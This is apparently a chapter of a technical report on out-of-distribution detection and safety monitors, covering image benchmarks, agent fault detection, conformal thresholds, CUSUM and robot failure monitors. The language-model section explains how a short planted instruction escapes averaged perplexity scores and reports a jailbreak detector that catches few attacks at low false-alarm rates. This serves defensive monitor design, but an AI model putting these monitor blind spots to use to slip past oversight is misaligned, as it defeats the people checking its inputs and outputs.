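*OpenOOD v1.5*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, presents the standard benchmark for image detectors. It covers datasets as large as ImageNet-1K, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. It divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD images, which belong to new classes that resemble the training classes, and far-OOD images, which are more obviously different, such as close-ups of textures.

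In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their boxes with other detectors on this benchmark. They took the other detectors' results from the original papers and the public leaderboard. The table gives AUROCs on ImageNet-1K for the classifiers ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, which is a transformer, like most language models.

| Detector | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, far | ViT-B/16, near |
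|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ASH | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

No family of detectors performs best in every case. The boxes are the most consistent, but those results come from their inventors. SCALE, which adjusts the strength of the activations before scoring, reached 0.97 and 0.81 on ResNet-50 but has no published results on the transformers.

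Changing the classifier can affect detection performance more than changing the detector. ASH, which also alters the activations, is one of the best methods on ResNet-50 but little better than guessing on ViT-B/16. The plain Mahalanobis distance does well on ViT-B/16 and poorly on ResNet-50. A builder who picks the top method from a leaderboard could therefore end up with one of the worst for their model.

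Every method in the table except ASH on the transformer does clearly worse on near shifts than on far ones. For example, at a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, the boxes on ResNet-50 misclassify 22% of the other group on far shifts and 66% on near ones.

Near and far shifts are easier to detect from different layers, which is part of the difficulty. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, boxes that used only the layer just before the output had an AUROC of 0.83 on far shifts and 0.80 on near ones. Adding activations from the last four convolutional layers raised the AUROC on far shifts to 0.90 but lowered it on near shifts to 0.76. Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which distinguish a handwritten digit from a photograph but not one kind of animal from another.

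Training on outliers, which are examples of unfamiliar inputs, can help with near shifts. *RankOOD* (2025), which uses the order in which a classifier ranks the classes, came second on near shifts on average across three sets of small photographs, behind a method trained on outliers. On far shifts, however, *RankOOD* beat the methods trained on outliers in two of the three sets.

Published settings may not work on other kinds of image, because researchers developed and tuned most of these detectors on everyday photographs. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) therefore searched for new settings on every benchmark, using unfamiliar validation images where the benchmark supplied them. Somebody building a monitor for X-rays or factory parts should expect to search for new settings too. Yahiaoui and colleagues did not use unfamiliar validation images,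 because their results changed little from one setting to another.

### Comparisons on a simulated agent

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a fault can show in how its observations change over time even when each one looks normal. In July 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. The researchers fitted each detector to 30 normal flights. They then ran 20 flights for each of nine faults, such as noisy sensors or a stuck engine control, and introduced the fault a third of the way through each flight.

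The AUROCs compare each faulty flight with a normal one at the same moments. Otherwise, a detector whose score rises during every flight would get a high AUROC. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when the researchers compared flights this way. The delay is the average number of steps from the fault to the first alarm, counting 334 steps for a flight with no alarm.

| Detector | AUROC | Delay |
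|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density of single states | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.649 | 109 |

The top detector uses an ensemble to predict the next state from the current state and action, then measures how far the closest prediction is from the actual next state. The second computes statistics such as averages and slopes over a short window. The other two detectors averaged close to 0.5.

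Again, no detector was best at everything. Time-series features had an AUROC of 0.999 on noisy sensors but only 0.53 when the sensor readings arrived late. The prediction model was the best on late readings, at 0.70. Late readings are hard to catch because each is a genuine reading from a few steps earlier. Small faults were also harder to detect than large ones. The prediction model's AUROC was 0.61 for the mildest distortion of the spacecraft's motion and 0.93 for the strongest.

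The detector with the highest score was not the fastest to raise an alarm. For the strongest distortion, the prediction model scored 0.927 and took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm, while the detector using time-series features scored 0.899 and took 27. The prediction model was slow because its threshold was set to the highest score from a set of normal flights, so a lower threshold might have made it faster. As configured, the time-series detector would be far more useful for a spacecraft about to crash. These results come from one simulated task and one trained agent, so the order could easily change with another task or agent.

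### Language models

A large language model is trained on text about nearly everything, so very few prompts are unlike all of its training data, and those few are not especially likely to be dangerous. Builders also often cannot examine that data. It therefore usually makes more sense to fit the detector to the prompts a particular service normally receives. A request for a sonnet, for example, is ordinary for the language model but unusual for a bank's customer assistant. "In-distribution" then refers to the detector's training data instead of the model's, and the monitor's job is closer to checking an operational design domain (ODD).

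Detectors for vision-language models already work in a similar way. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) covers detectors that compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with "negative texts" that describe other things. The list of names defines what counts as familiar, regardless of what else the model saw in training. With the ImageNet-1K classes as the list, the method had an AUROC of 0.97 on textures and 0.84 on NINCO, a collection of near-OOD photographs, so the gap between near and far shifts remained despite the model's vast training data.

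For text, the nearest equivalent of a confidence score is how surprising the model finds the prompt. If the prompt has $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A text whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 0.01 scores 4.6. This catches garbled text, but a harmful request in plain English scores low and a harmless list of serial numbers scores high.

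Averaging also hides short passages. Suppose someone plants a 20-token instruction in a 2,000-token document, and the instruction scores 6 per token while the rest scores 2. The average rises only from 2.00 to 2.04. Scoring the text in short windows avoids this, but it creates more chances for a false alarm.

Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and boxes can all use a language model's activations, such as those at the last token of the prompt. The builder then needs access to the model's internals and has to refit the detector whenever the model changes. The activations also reflect the subject of the prompt, so a harmless prompt on a new subject may score higher than an attempt at misuse on a familiar one. Tests on photographs do not show how serious this problem is for language models, so builders need to try the scores on their own logged prompts, with examples of the misuse they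 want to catch.

The model's confidence in its answer is not a safe substitute, as Fauzan and Surya's tests in fog showed.

An agent built on a language model raises the same problem as late sensor readings. Suppose an office assistant often opens customer files and often emails outside addresses, but never does one right after the other. If it began to, only the sequence would be unusual, so the detector has to score several steps together.

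### Choosing a detector

Limits on access usually rule out several detectors before their accuracy is compared. It is worth testing more than one of the rest on the actual model, using examples both near to and far from the training distribution. A check on the input that takes little compute can run alongside one on the activations, since the two tend to miss different cases. Ferreira and colleagues add that deliberate attacks are likely to fool generic monitors and need specific defences.

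The table assumes that the builder also has some normal data left over for setting a threshold.

| What the monitor can read | Data for fitting | Added time per input | Detector to try | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | Unlabelled normal inputs | Very little | Input statistics | New objects in ordinary light |
| Raw input | Unlabelled normal inputs | One or more passes through another network | Reconstruction error | Inputs that the network copies well |
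| Output probabilities | None | Almost none | Softmax confidence or entropy | Confident mistakes |
| Raw class scores | None | Almost none | Energy | Unfamiliar inputs with high raw scores |
| Activations | Many labelled normal inputs | Little | Relative Mahalanobis distance | Inputs in gaps within a class |
| Activations | Normal inputs, kept in storage | Grows with the number stored | Nearest neighbours | Inputs close to an odd training example |
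| Activations | Normal inputs that the model gets right | Little | Boxes | Inputs in the empty parts of a box |
| Outputs of several models | Enough to train them all | One pass per extra model | Ensemble disagreement | Mistakes that the models share |
| States over time | Normal runs | Little, but needs a window of steps | Time-series features | Readings that are normal but late |
| States and actions over time | Normal runs | Passes through a prediction model | Error in predicting the next state | Small changes in how the system responds |

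## Setting thresholds and turning scores into alarms

Even a good detector works poorly as a monitor if its threshold is wrong, as one of the SelfOracle models showed. Published work often gives little guidance on choosing a threshold. Correia and colleagues found that most studies of anomaly detection in time series choose thresholds in ways that disregard real-world conditions. People deploying a monitor usually have plenty of normal data but few examples of what will go wrong, so the most common methods set the threshold from normal data alone.

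### Quantiles and p-values

The simplest method uses a calibration set, which is normal data that the engineers did not use to fit the detector. The data must be separate because an autoencoder, for example, reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold based on the training images would be too low. The engineers score every calibration case, choose an acceptable false alarm rate, and set the threshold at the matching quantile. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score from the bottom, which leaves nine scores above it.

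Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that make no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution, expresses the same rule as a p-value. For $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(x)\}}{n + 1}$$

If 4 of the 999 calibration cases score at least as high as the new input, then $p = 5/1000 = 0.005$. The monitor raises an alarm when $p$ is at most the target rate $\alpha$, so this input sets off an alarm at a target of 1%.

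The 1s added in the formula count the new input itself. If that input is normal, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000 scores, so it has a 5 in 1,000 chance of being among the top five. Under this formula, $p$ cannot fall below $1/(n+1)$, so a target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases, and a target of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The usual alternative to conformal thresholds is to fit a bell curve to the calibration scores. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) compared the two approaches on robots. Conformal thresholds generally did better, though the bell curve matched or beat them on some tasks where the scores were close to that shape.

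### What the guarantee covers

The p-value is valid if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Summer calibration images and a new winter image are not exchangeable, and neither are consecutive video frames, because shuffling the frames would destroy the smooth change from one to the next.

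Under exchangeability, the probability of a false alarm on a new normal case is at most $\alpha$. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so the false-alarm rate with the set they have may be higher than $\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of calibration scores that are low by chance, which tend to make the p-values of all later inputs too small.

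Chance affects the true false-alarm rate most when the calibration set is small. With 19 cases and a target of 5%, the threshold is the highest calibration score. There is about a one in seven chance ($0.9^{19}$) that all 19 scores fall in the lower 90% of the distribution, which would put the true false-alarm rate above 10%. With 999 cases and a target of 1%, the true rate is usually within about 0.3 percentage points of the target.

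The guarantee limits false alarms on normal data but not misses. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it while flagging only 1% of hazardous inputs, the same rate as for normal ones. The variational autoencoder that copied plain grey images better than the photographs it had trained on would also satisfy the guarantee, although it would almost never detect thick fog.

### When hazards are rare

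A low false-alarm rate can still mean that nearly every alarm is false. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are hazardous, and its builders can choose between two thresholds:

| Hazards detected | False positive rate | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 5 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 60 | 40 | about 1,000 | 5.7% |

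The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are hazardous, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1 - \pi) F}$$

Which threshold is better depends on the fallback. If each hazardous input leads to an error, acting on the first threshold's alarms is worthwhile only when an error does more than about 500 times as much harm as the fallback. For the second threshold, an error must do more than about 18 times as much harm. The first threshold might be justified if the fallback is easing off the accelerator, but probably not if it is braking hard on a motorway. If the fallback is a person, 50,000 false alarms will make them less attentive, and operators may respond by loosening the threshold.

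A low false-alarm rate per input can also still mean frequent false alarms. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate means 1,080 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 108,000. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 107,999 calibration frames. An hour of video contains that many, but it would not be enough in practice because its frames are far from independent.

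### Several alarms in a row

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several consecutive alarms. If frames were independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame would raise three false alarms in a row about once in a million frames, or once every nine hours at 30 frames per second.

Real frames are not independent, because whatever makes one frame look odd, such as a shadow or an unusual lorry, is usually still there in the next. Suppose that after one false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of causing another. The 1,080 alarms an hour then come in about 108 runs that average ten frames each. A run lasts at least three frames with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so requiring three in a row still leaves about 87 false alarms an hour.

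Requiring a longer run of high scores before raising an alarm prevents more false alarms but delays every true one. At 30 frames per second, the monitor would have to wait more than 60 frames to avoid a false alarm from an unfamiliar but harmless road sign that stays in view for two seconds.

### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Counting alarms also discards information, because a frame just below the threshold counts the same as a perfectly ordinary one. The cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, uses the scores themselves. It keeps a running total $S_t$ of how far each score exceeds an allowance $\delta$, and never lets the total fall below zero:

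$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s(x_t) - \delta)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. In the car example, clear frames mostly score between 1 and 3, and the threshold for single frames is 4. Steady haze that scores 2.8 a frame never crosses that threshold, however long it lasts. With $\delta = 2.5$ and $h = 3$, the total keeps returning to zero in clear conditions, because clear frames average 2. In the haze, it grows by 0.3 a frame and passes the limit on the eleventh frame. A frame of dense fog that scores 9 adds 6.5 and sets off the alarm at once.

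If the score averages $\mu$ after the shift, CUSUM takes roughly $h/(\mu - \delta)$ frames to raise an alarm. Raising $\delta$ or $h$ reduces false alarms but lengthens this delay, especially for mild shifts. CUSUM therefore works well for detecting a lens that slowly gets dirty, but it cannot give early warning of a hazard that appears in a single frame.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale does something similar with p-values, like a gambler who bets at every frame that the data are no longer normal. The stake starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it.

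On normal data the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier is then

$$\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}\,dp = 1$$

so the bet is fair. In a fair game, the probability of ever multiplying the stake by 100 is at most 1%, however long the game lasts. An alarm at 100 thus limits the chance of a false alarm over the system's whole period of operation, which a threshold on single frames cannot do. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start would raise the stake to 125 and trigger it. To avoid having to choose $\varepsilon$, engineers often average the result over all values from 0 to 1.

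This limit requires independent p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that p-values computed from one shared calibration set are each valid on their own but depend on one another. If the calibration scores happen to be low, normal data keep producing p-values that are too small, and the stake can grow even though nothing has changed. Correlated video frames have the same effect over shorter periods.

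The martingale can also be slow to raise an alarm. On normal data with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the stake typically shrinks by about 18% a frame. After 100 normal frames it is about four billionths, and reaching 100 takes 15 frames with p-values of 0.01, compared with three from the starting stake of 1. Engineers can compute the martingale over only the latest frames, or feed its logarithm into CUSUM, whose total cannot fall below zero. Both methods shorten the delay but lose the lifetime limit on false alarms.

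### Autoencoders with conformal detection

Two researchers at Vanderbilt University combined these methods with reconstruction error. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that an alarm based on a single p-value is oversensitive. Their monitor therefore works through several steps for each camera frame:

1. A variational autoencoder produces several random copies of the frame, usually ten.
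2. Each copy's reconstruction error gets a p-value from the calibration set.
3. A martingale combines these p-values.
4. CUSUM adds up the martingale's logarithm from frame to frame.

A second version replaces the autoencoder with a network that maps normal images close to a central point, and scores each image by its distance from that point. It produces one p-value per frame and runs the martingale over the latest 5 to 20 frames.

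Both versions were tested on a simulated car that has to brake as it approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 kilometres an hour. Its distance estimator was trained only on light rain, and in 92 of 200 test runs the rain became heavier than anything in training. With ten copies per frame and suitable settings, the autoencoder version detected all 92 and raised no alarm in the other 108 runs. Its average delay was 18.7 frames, or 0.93 seconds at 20 frames a second, in which the car travels about 25 metres. The second version, with a window of 20 frames, also made no mistakes and had an average delay of 13.3 frames.

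These are good results from a small test. One normal run in the paper lasts seven seconds, and 108 runs of that length would add up to about 13 minutes of driving. Seeing no false alarms in 13 minutes is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for settings that kept the delay below 25 frames, and they describe no separate runs for that search. Speed also limits the choice of settings. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, and the autoencoder took 37 milliseconds to make and score ten copies but 75 for twenty. The second version needed about 2 milliseconds.

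Copies of the same frame are also weak evidence that the frame is unusual, because whatever is odd about it appears in all of them. In one normal run, the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values fell until the car had passed the sign.

A 2021 follow-up, *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, supports this doubt. Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues again made ten copies of each input. They expected a martingale over the ten p-values to beat a single p-value for the average error, but found no consistent difference. On handwritten digits from classes left out of training, the AUROC was 0.93 with the martingale and 0.94 with the average. On vibrations from a gearbox under an unfamiliar load, it was 0.69 with the martingale and 0.68 with the average. The martingale is probably more useful for combining evidence over time than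 across copies of one input.

### Thresholds for whole robot runs

Recent work on robots avoids the problem of correlated frames by calibrating on whole runs, where a run is one attempt at a task, such as folding a towel. The monitored model is a policy that chooses the robot's movements from camera images. Frames within a run depend on each other, but separate runs under the same conditions can be exchangeable.

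The simplest version takes the highest score from each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from those maxima. The false-alarm target then applies to the whole run, so at $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of new successful runs should cause any alarm.

A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal peak, so it may miss a smaller rise during an otherwise quiet part of the task. A time-varying threshold follows the normal pattern of scores:

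1. Divide the successful calibration runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, compute the average score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $w_t$ for each moment $t$ of the task.
3. For each run $j$ in the second group, find its largest excess over the average, $D_j = \max_t\,(s_{j,t} - \mu_t)/w_t$.
4. Take a high quantile $q$ of these excesses, and set the threshold at $\mu_t + q\,w_t$.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Xu, Nguyen and colleagues used this threshold in FAIL-Detect, a monitor that learns only from successful runs. Its best score comes from a network that turns normal observations into standard Gaussian noise and tends to produce values that are too large for unusual ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Both figures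 are somewhat inflated because they use whichever score did best in each test.

Several of the thresholds for real robots were based on only 12 to 18 runs in the second group. A 5% guarantee needs at least 19 runs, so it cannot strictly hold for those thresholds.

A monitor for surgical robots reached much higher detection rates. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, trained a model on how the camera view normally changes in response to the robot's commands. For each of four tasks, they set a constant threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 95.6% of 320 failed runs, an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. It raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs. Both were in the same task, giving that task a false alarm rate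 of 10% over its 20 successful runs. Such unevenness is unsurprising with 19 calibration runs per task.

The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the failures, for example by opening the gripper. The monitor caught 98.7% of these and 87.8% of the failures that happened naturally. The camera's position affected detection far more than whether a failure was deliberate. With a fixed camera, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures.

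The evidence on constant and time-varying thresholds is mixed. For the wrist camera, a time-varying threshold lowered the detection rate to 87.5% but removed the false alarms. Xu and colleagues added a time-varying threshold to STAC, the monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree, and accuracy or speed improved in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold because a robot can work faster or slower in unfamiliar conditions, so its progress no longer matches the calibration runs. Rolland and colleagues keep the time-varying threshold but match each new image to the most similar moment in the recorded demonstrations.

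### Unfamiliar conditions and harmless anomalies

A monitor has to work in unfamiliar conditions, where exchangeability fails. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee is only approximate for tasks absent from the calibration runs. On real robots, Xu and colleagues found that thresholds from ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every run that began with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour, including successful ones. They got better results by calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but this requires knowing those conditions in advance.

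*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) instead added disturbed runs to the calibration set, with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions. This raised F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, in all four tests, but only by 0.004 to 0.04. When the detector was also trained on disturbed runs, the gains were 0.01 to 0.13. The mixed calibration set does not restore the guarantee, because the disturbances in real use will not occur in the same proportions.

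In unfamiliar conditions, many alarms correctly detect an anomaly that doesn't threaten the task, such as somebody walking past in the background. Rolland and colleagues use a vision-language model to check whether the anomaly behind each alarm threatens the task. The model receives the current image, a normal image from the same stage of the task and a heatmap of the unusual area. The whole system caught 85.8% of the frames that showed failures but raised false alarms on 25.2% of the others. The vision-language model also dismissed a few real failures.

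No threshold or filter can make an uninformative score useful. On a set of ten household and industrial tasks, a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, although it reached 0.81 on a separate soldering task.

### Limiting misses as well

Limiting misses requires examples of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a robot model's internal activations from both successful and failed runs. They then used further runs of both kinds to look for a threshold that, with 90% confidence, would keep the false alarm rate within a set limit and detect at least a set share of failures before they happened. If no threshold met both targets, the method returned none.

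In 14 repetitions of the experiment with different divisions of the data, every threshold that the method returned met both targets on familiar tasks. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of the repetitions. This is consistent with its guarantee, which limits the false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets, so the rate can exceed the target for many individual sets.

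On unfamiliar tasks, the new thresholds met the false-alarm target in 40 to 86% of cases and the detection target in 57 to 90%, depending on the targets chosen. The ordinary threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of cases. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, because that method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, which were presumably the hardest. Its false-alarm targets were also loose, allowing alarms on 10 to 50% of successful runs.

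Given upper limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms, Bayes' rule gives a minimum probability that an alarm is real, which depends on how often the robot fails. In these experiments, the minimum was 58 to 71%. For a monitor that catches at least 60% of failures and flags at most 20% of successes, it is 75% when half of all runs fail and 14% when one run in twenty fails.

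## Testing whether the monitor is reliable

A monitor can meet its false-alarm target and still miss most of the model's errors. To find out whether it makes a system safer, testers have to count the errors it catches, those it misses and the correct outputs it rejects, using cases that were not used to design it. Many studies instead report AUROC on a benchmark, which gives none of these counts.

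### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC is a ranking probability, but *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also writes it as an integral:

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 T(F)\,dF$$

Here $T(F)$ is the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is $F$. AUROC is therefore the average true positive rate over all false positive rates, including rates of 50% or 90% that would make a monitor useless. False positive rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC. A detector that catches nothing at false positive rates below 7% and everything at 7% or above has an AUROC of 0.93.

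Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a detector that comes close to this extreme. They studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a language model produce content it would otherwise refuse. The detector, MTK, compares the model's activations for a new prompt with its activations for stored harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 against a family of attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

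The averages show the same problem. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.96 over twelve families of attack. It caught an average of 74% of attacks at a threshold intended to give a 5% false alarm rate, but only 17% at one intended to give 1%.

Even a perfect AUROC can leave little room for error in setting the threshold. *Bounded AUKS* (2026) points out that the AUROC can be 1 whether the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores is wide or negligible. If clear frames score up to 3.00 and foggy ones start at 3.01, the AUROC is 1, but an engineer who adds a small margin and sets the threshold at 3.2 may miss some foggy frames. If the foggy frames start at 9, any threshold between 3 and 9 works.

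AUROC also depends on which unfamiliar cases the evaluators choose. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, an evaluator who tested the prediction model only on strong faults would report a much higher AUROC than one who used mild faults. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For a stuck engine control, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.92, but when set to catch 95% of faulty cases, it also flagged 51% of normal ones.

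Finally, a benchmark that labels cases only as familiar or unfamiliar doesn't measure whether the model was wrong. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of an image classifier, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other. The CutMix version was better at telling familiar photographs from handwritten digits, but its confidence was less useful for identifying which familiar photographs it had misclassified. When the researchers counted both kinds of failure together, the ordinary version did better.

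AUROC and similar averages are still useful for shortlisting detectors. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compared detectors in 48 settings. In 83% of them, the winner on a measure that averages over all thresholds was also among the winners on the false positive rate at 95% detection. Part of this agreement comes from ties, because the false positive rate produced an average of 4.1 joint winners, compared with 2.5 for the other measure.

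### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Three measures come closer to what a builder needs. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced them, and Dario and colleagues used a simple version in their runway experiment. For $n$ test cases, let $f(x_i)$ be the model's answer, $y_i$ the correct one, and $m(x_i)$ equal to 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. Then

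$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1\}$$

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \neq y_i,\; m(x_i) = 0\}$$

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1\}$$

Safety gain (SG) is the share of all cases in which the model makes an error and the monitor catches it. Residual hazard (RH) is the share in which the model makes an error and the monitor misses it, and availability cost (AC) is the share in which the monitor rejects a correct output. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate $e$. Dividing safety gain by $e$ gives the proportion of errors the monitor catches, and dividing availability cost by $1 - e$ gives the false positive rate.

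This version treats all errors as equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues point out that reading a 30 speed-limit sign as 20 is less harmful than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit, so a builder may need to weight errors by their harm.

### The runway experiment

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway model, a small, fast object detector called YOLOv5-n, and to its three monitors. The monitors check the operational design domain (ODD), how familiar the image is (OOD) and the model's activations (OMS).

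The training set contained 6,410 images of 22 runways, and the validation set contained 1,458 images of five other runways. All of these were synthetic views from Google Earth Studio that fell inside the ODD. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of another 79 runways, including some from outside the ODD.

The images were split by runway to prevent leakage, which occurs when information about the test cases gets into the design. Pictures of the same runway are very similar, so a random split would have put near-copies of some training images in the validation set and made the results too optimistic for an airport the model had never seen.

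Dario and colleagues counted the model as wrong on an image if it missed the runway or drew a box that did not match the correct box. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least 70% of the area they cover together. A box of the right size therefore fails if it is shifted sideways by 18% of its width.

By this standard, the model was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The paper also reports that the model found 78.1% of the runways, which would imply an error rate of at least 21.9%, and does not explain the difference. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, gives the share of rejected images on which the model was wrong.

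| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

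Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, cutting the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the model had been right about them.

### Comparison with random rejection

Rejecting images at random also catches errors. If a monitor rejects a random share $r$ of the images, then on average

$$\text{RH} = (1 - r)\,e, \qquad \text{AC} = r\,(1 - e)$$

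The three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images. Rejecting that many at random would leave a residual hazard of 12.0% and have an availability cost of 32.6%. The monitors did only slightly better, at 10.5% and 31.1%.

The OOD monitor contributes little to this small advantage. It rejected 19.1% of the images, and the model was wrong on 21% of those (4.1 out of 19.1), hardly more than the model's error rate on all images. The OMS monitor was more selective, and the model was wrong on 38% of the images that monitor rejected.

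On Dario and colleagues' test set, adding the OOD monitor to the ODD and OMS monitors worked no better than rejecting the same number of extra images at random. The model is wrong on about 18% of the images that the ODD and OMS monitors accept. The OOD monitor rejects another 13.1% of all images, and the model is wrong on about 18% of those too. Dario and colleagues argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined safety gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence, because monitors that rejected images independently at random would also catch mostly different errors.

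The comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor. An aircraft outside the approach region should not rely on the system even if the model detects the runway, so some of the availability lost to that monitor is intended. The OOD monitor can be defended on different grounds, because its main purpose is to catch degraded images.

The monitor's rejection rate of 19% is still surprisingly high. It sets limits on four image properties, and the paper gives 1% as an example of the quantile it uses. Even if it excluded 1% at both ends of every property, it would reject at most 8% of images like those in the training set. The higher rate suggests that the new runways, or the approaches from outside the ODD, look different from the training images.

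### The same monitors on corrupted images

For the second test, Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 images in 15 ways, with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. They left out the ODD monitor, because corrupting a picture does not change the recorded position of the aircraft. These are some of the results for the OOD monitor:

| Corruption | Model's error rate | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
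|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 40.0% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |

Under mild Gaussian noise, the monitor achieved zero residual hazard by rejecting 99.8% of the images, though the model was right on 68% of them. A monitor that rejects everything has zero residual hazard in every test, so this figure means little without the availability cost.

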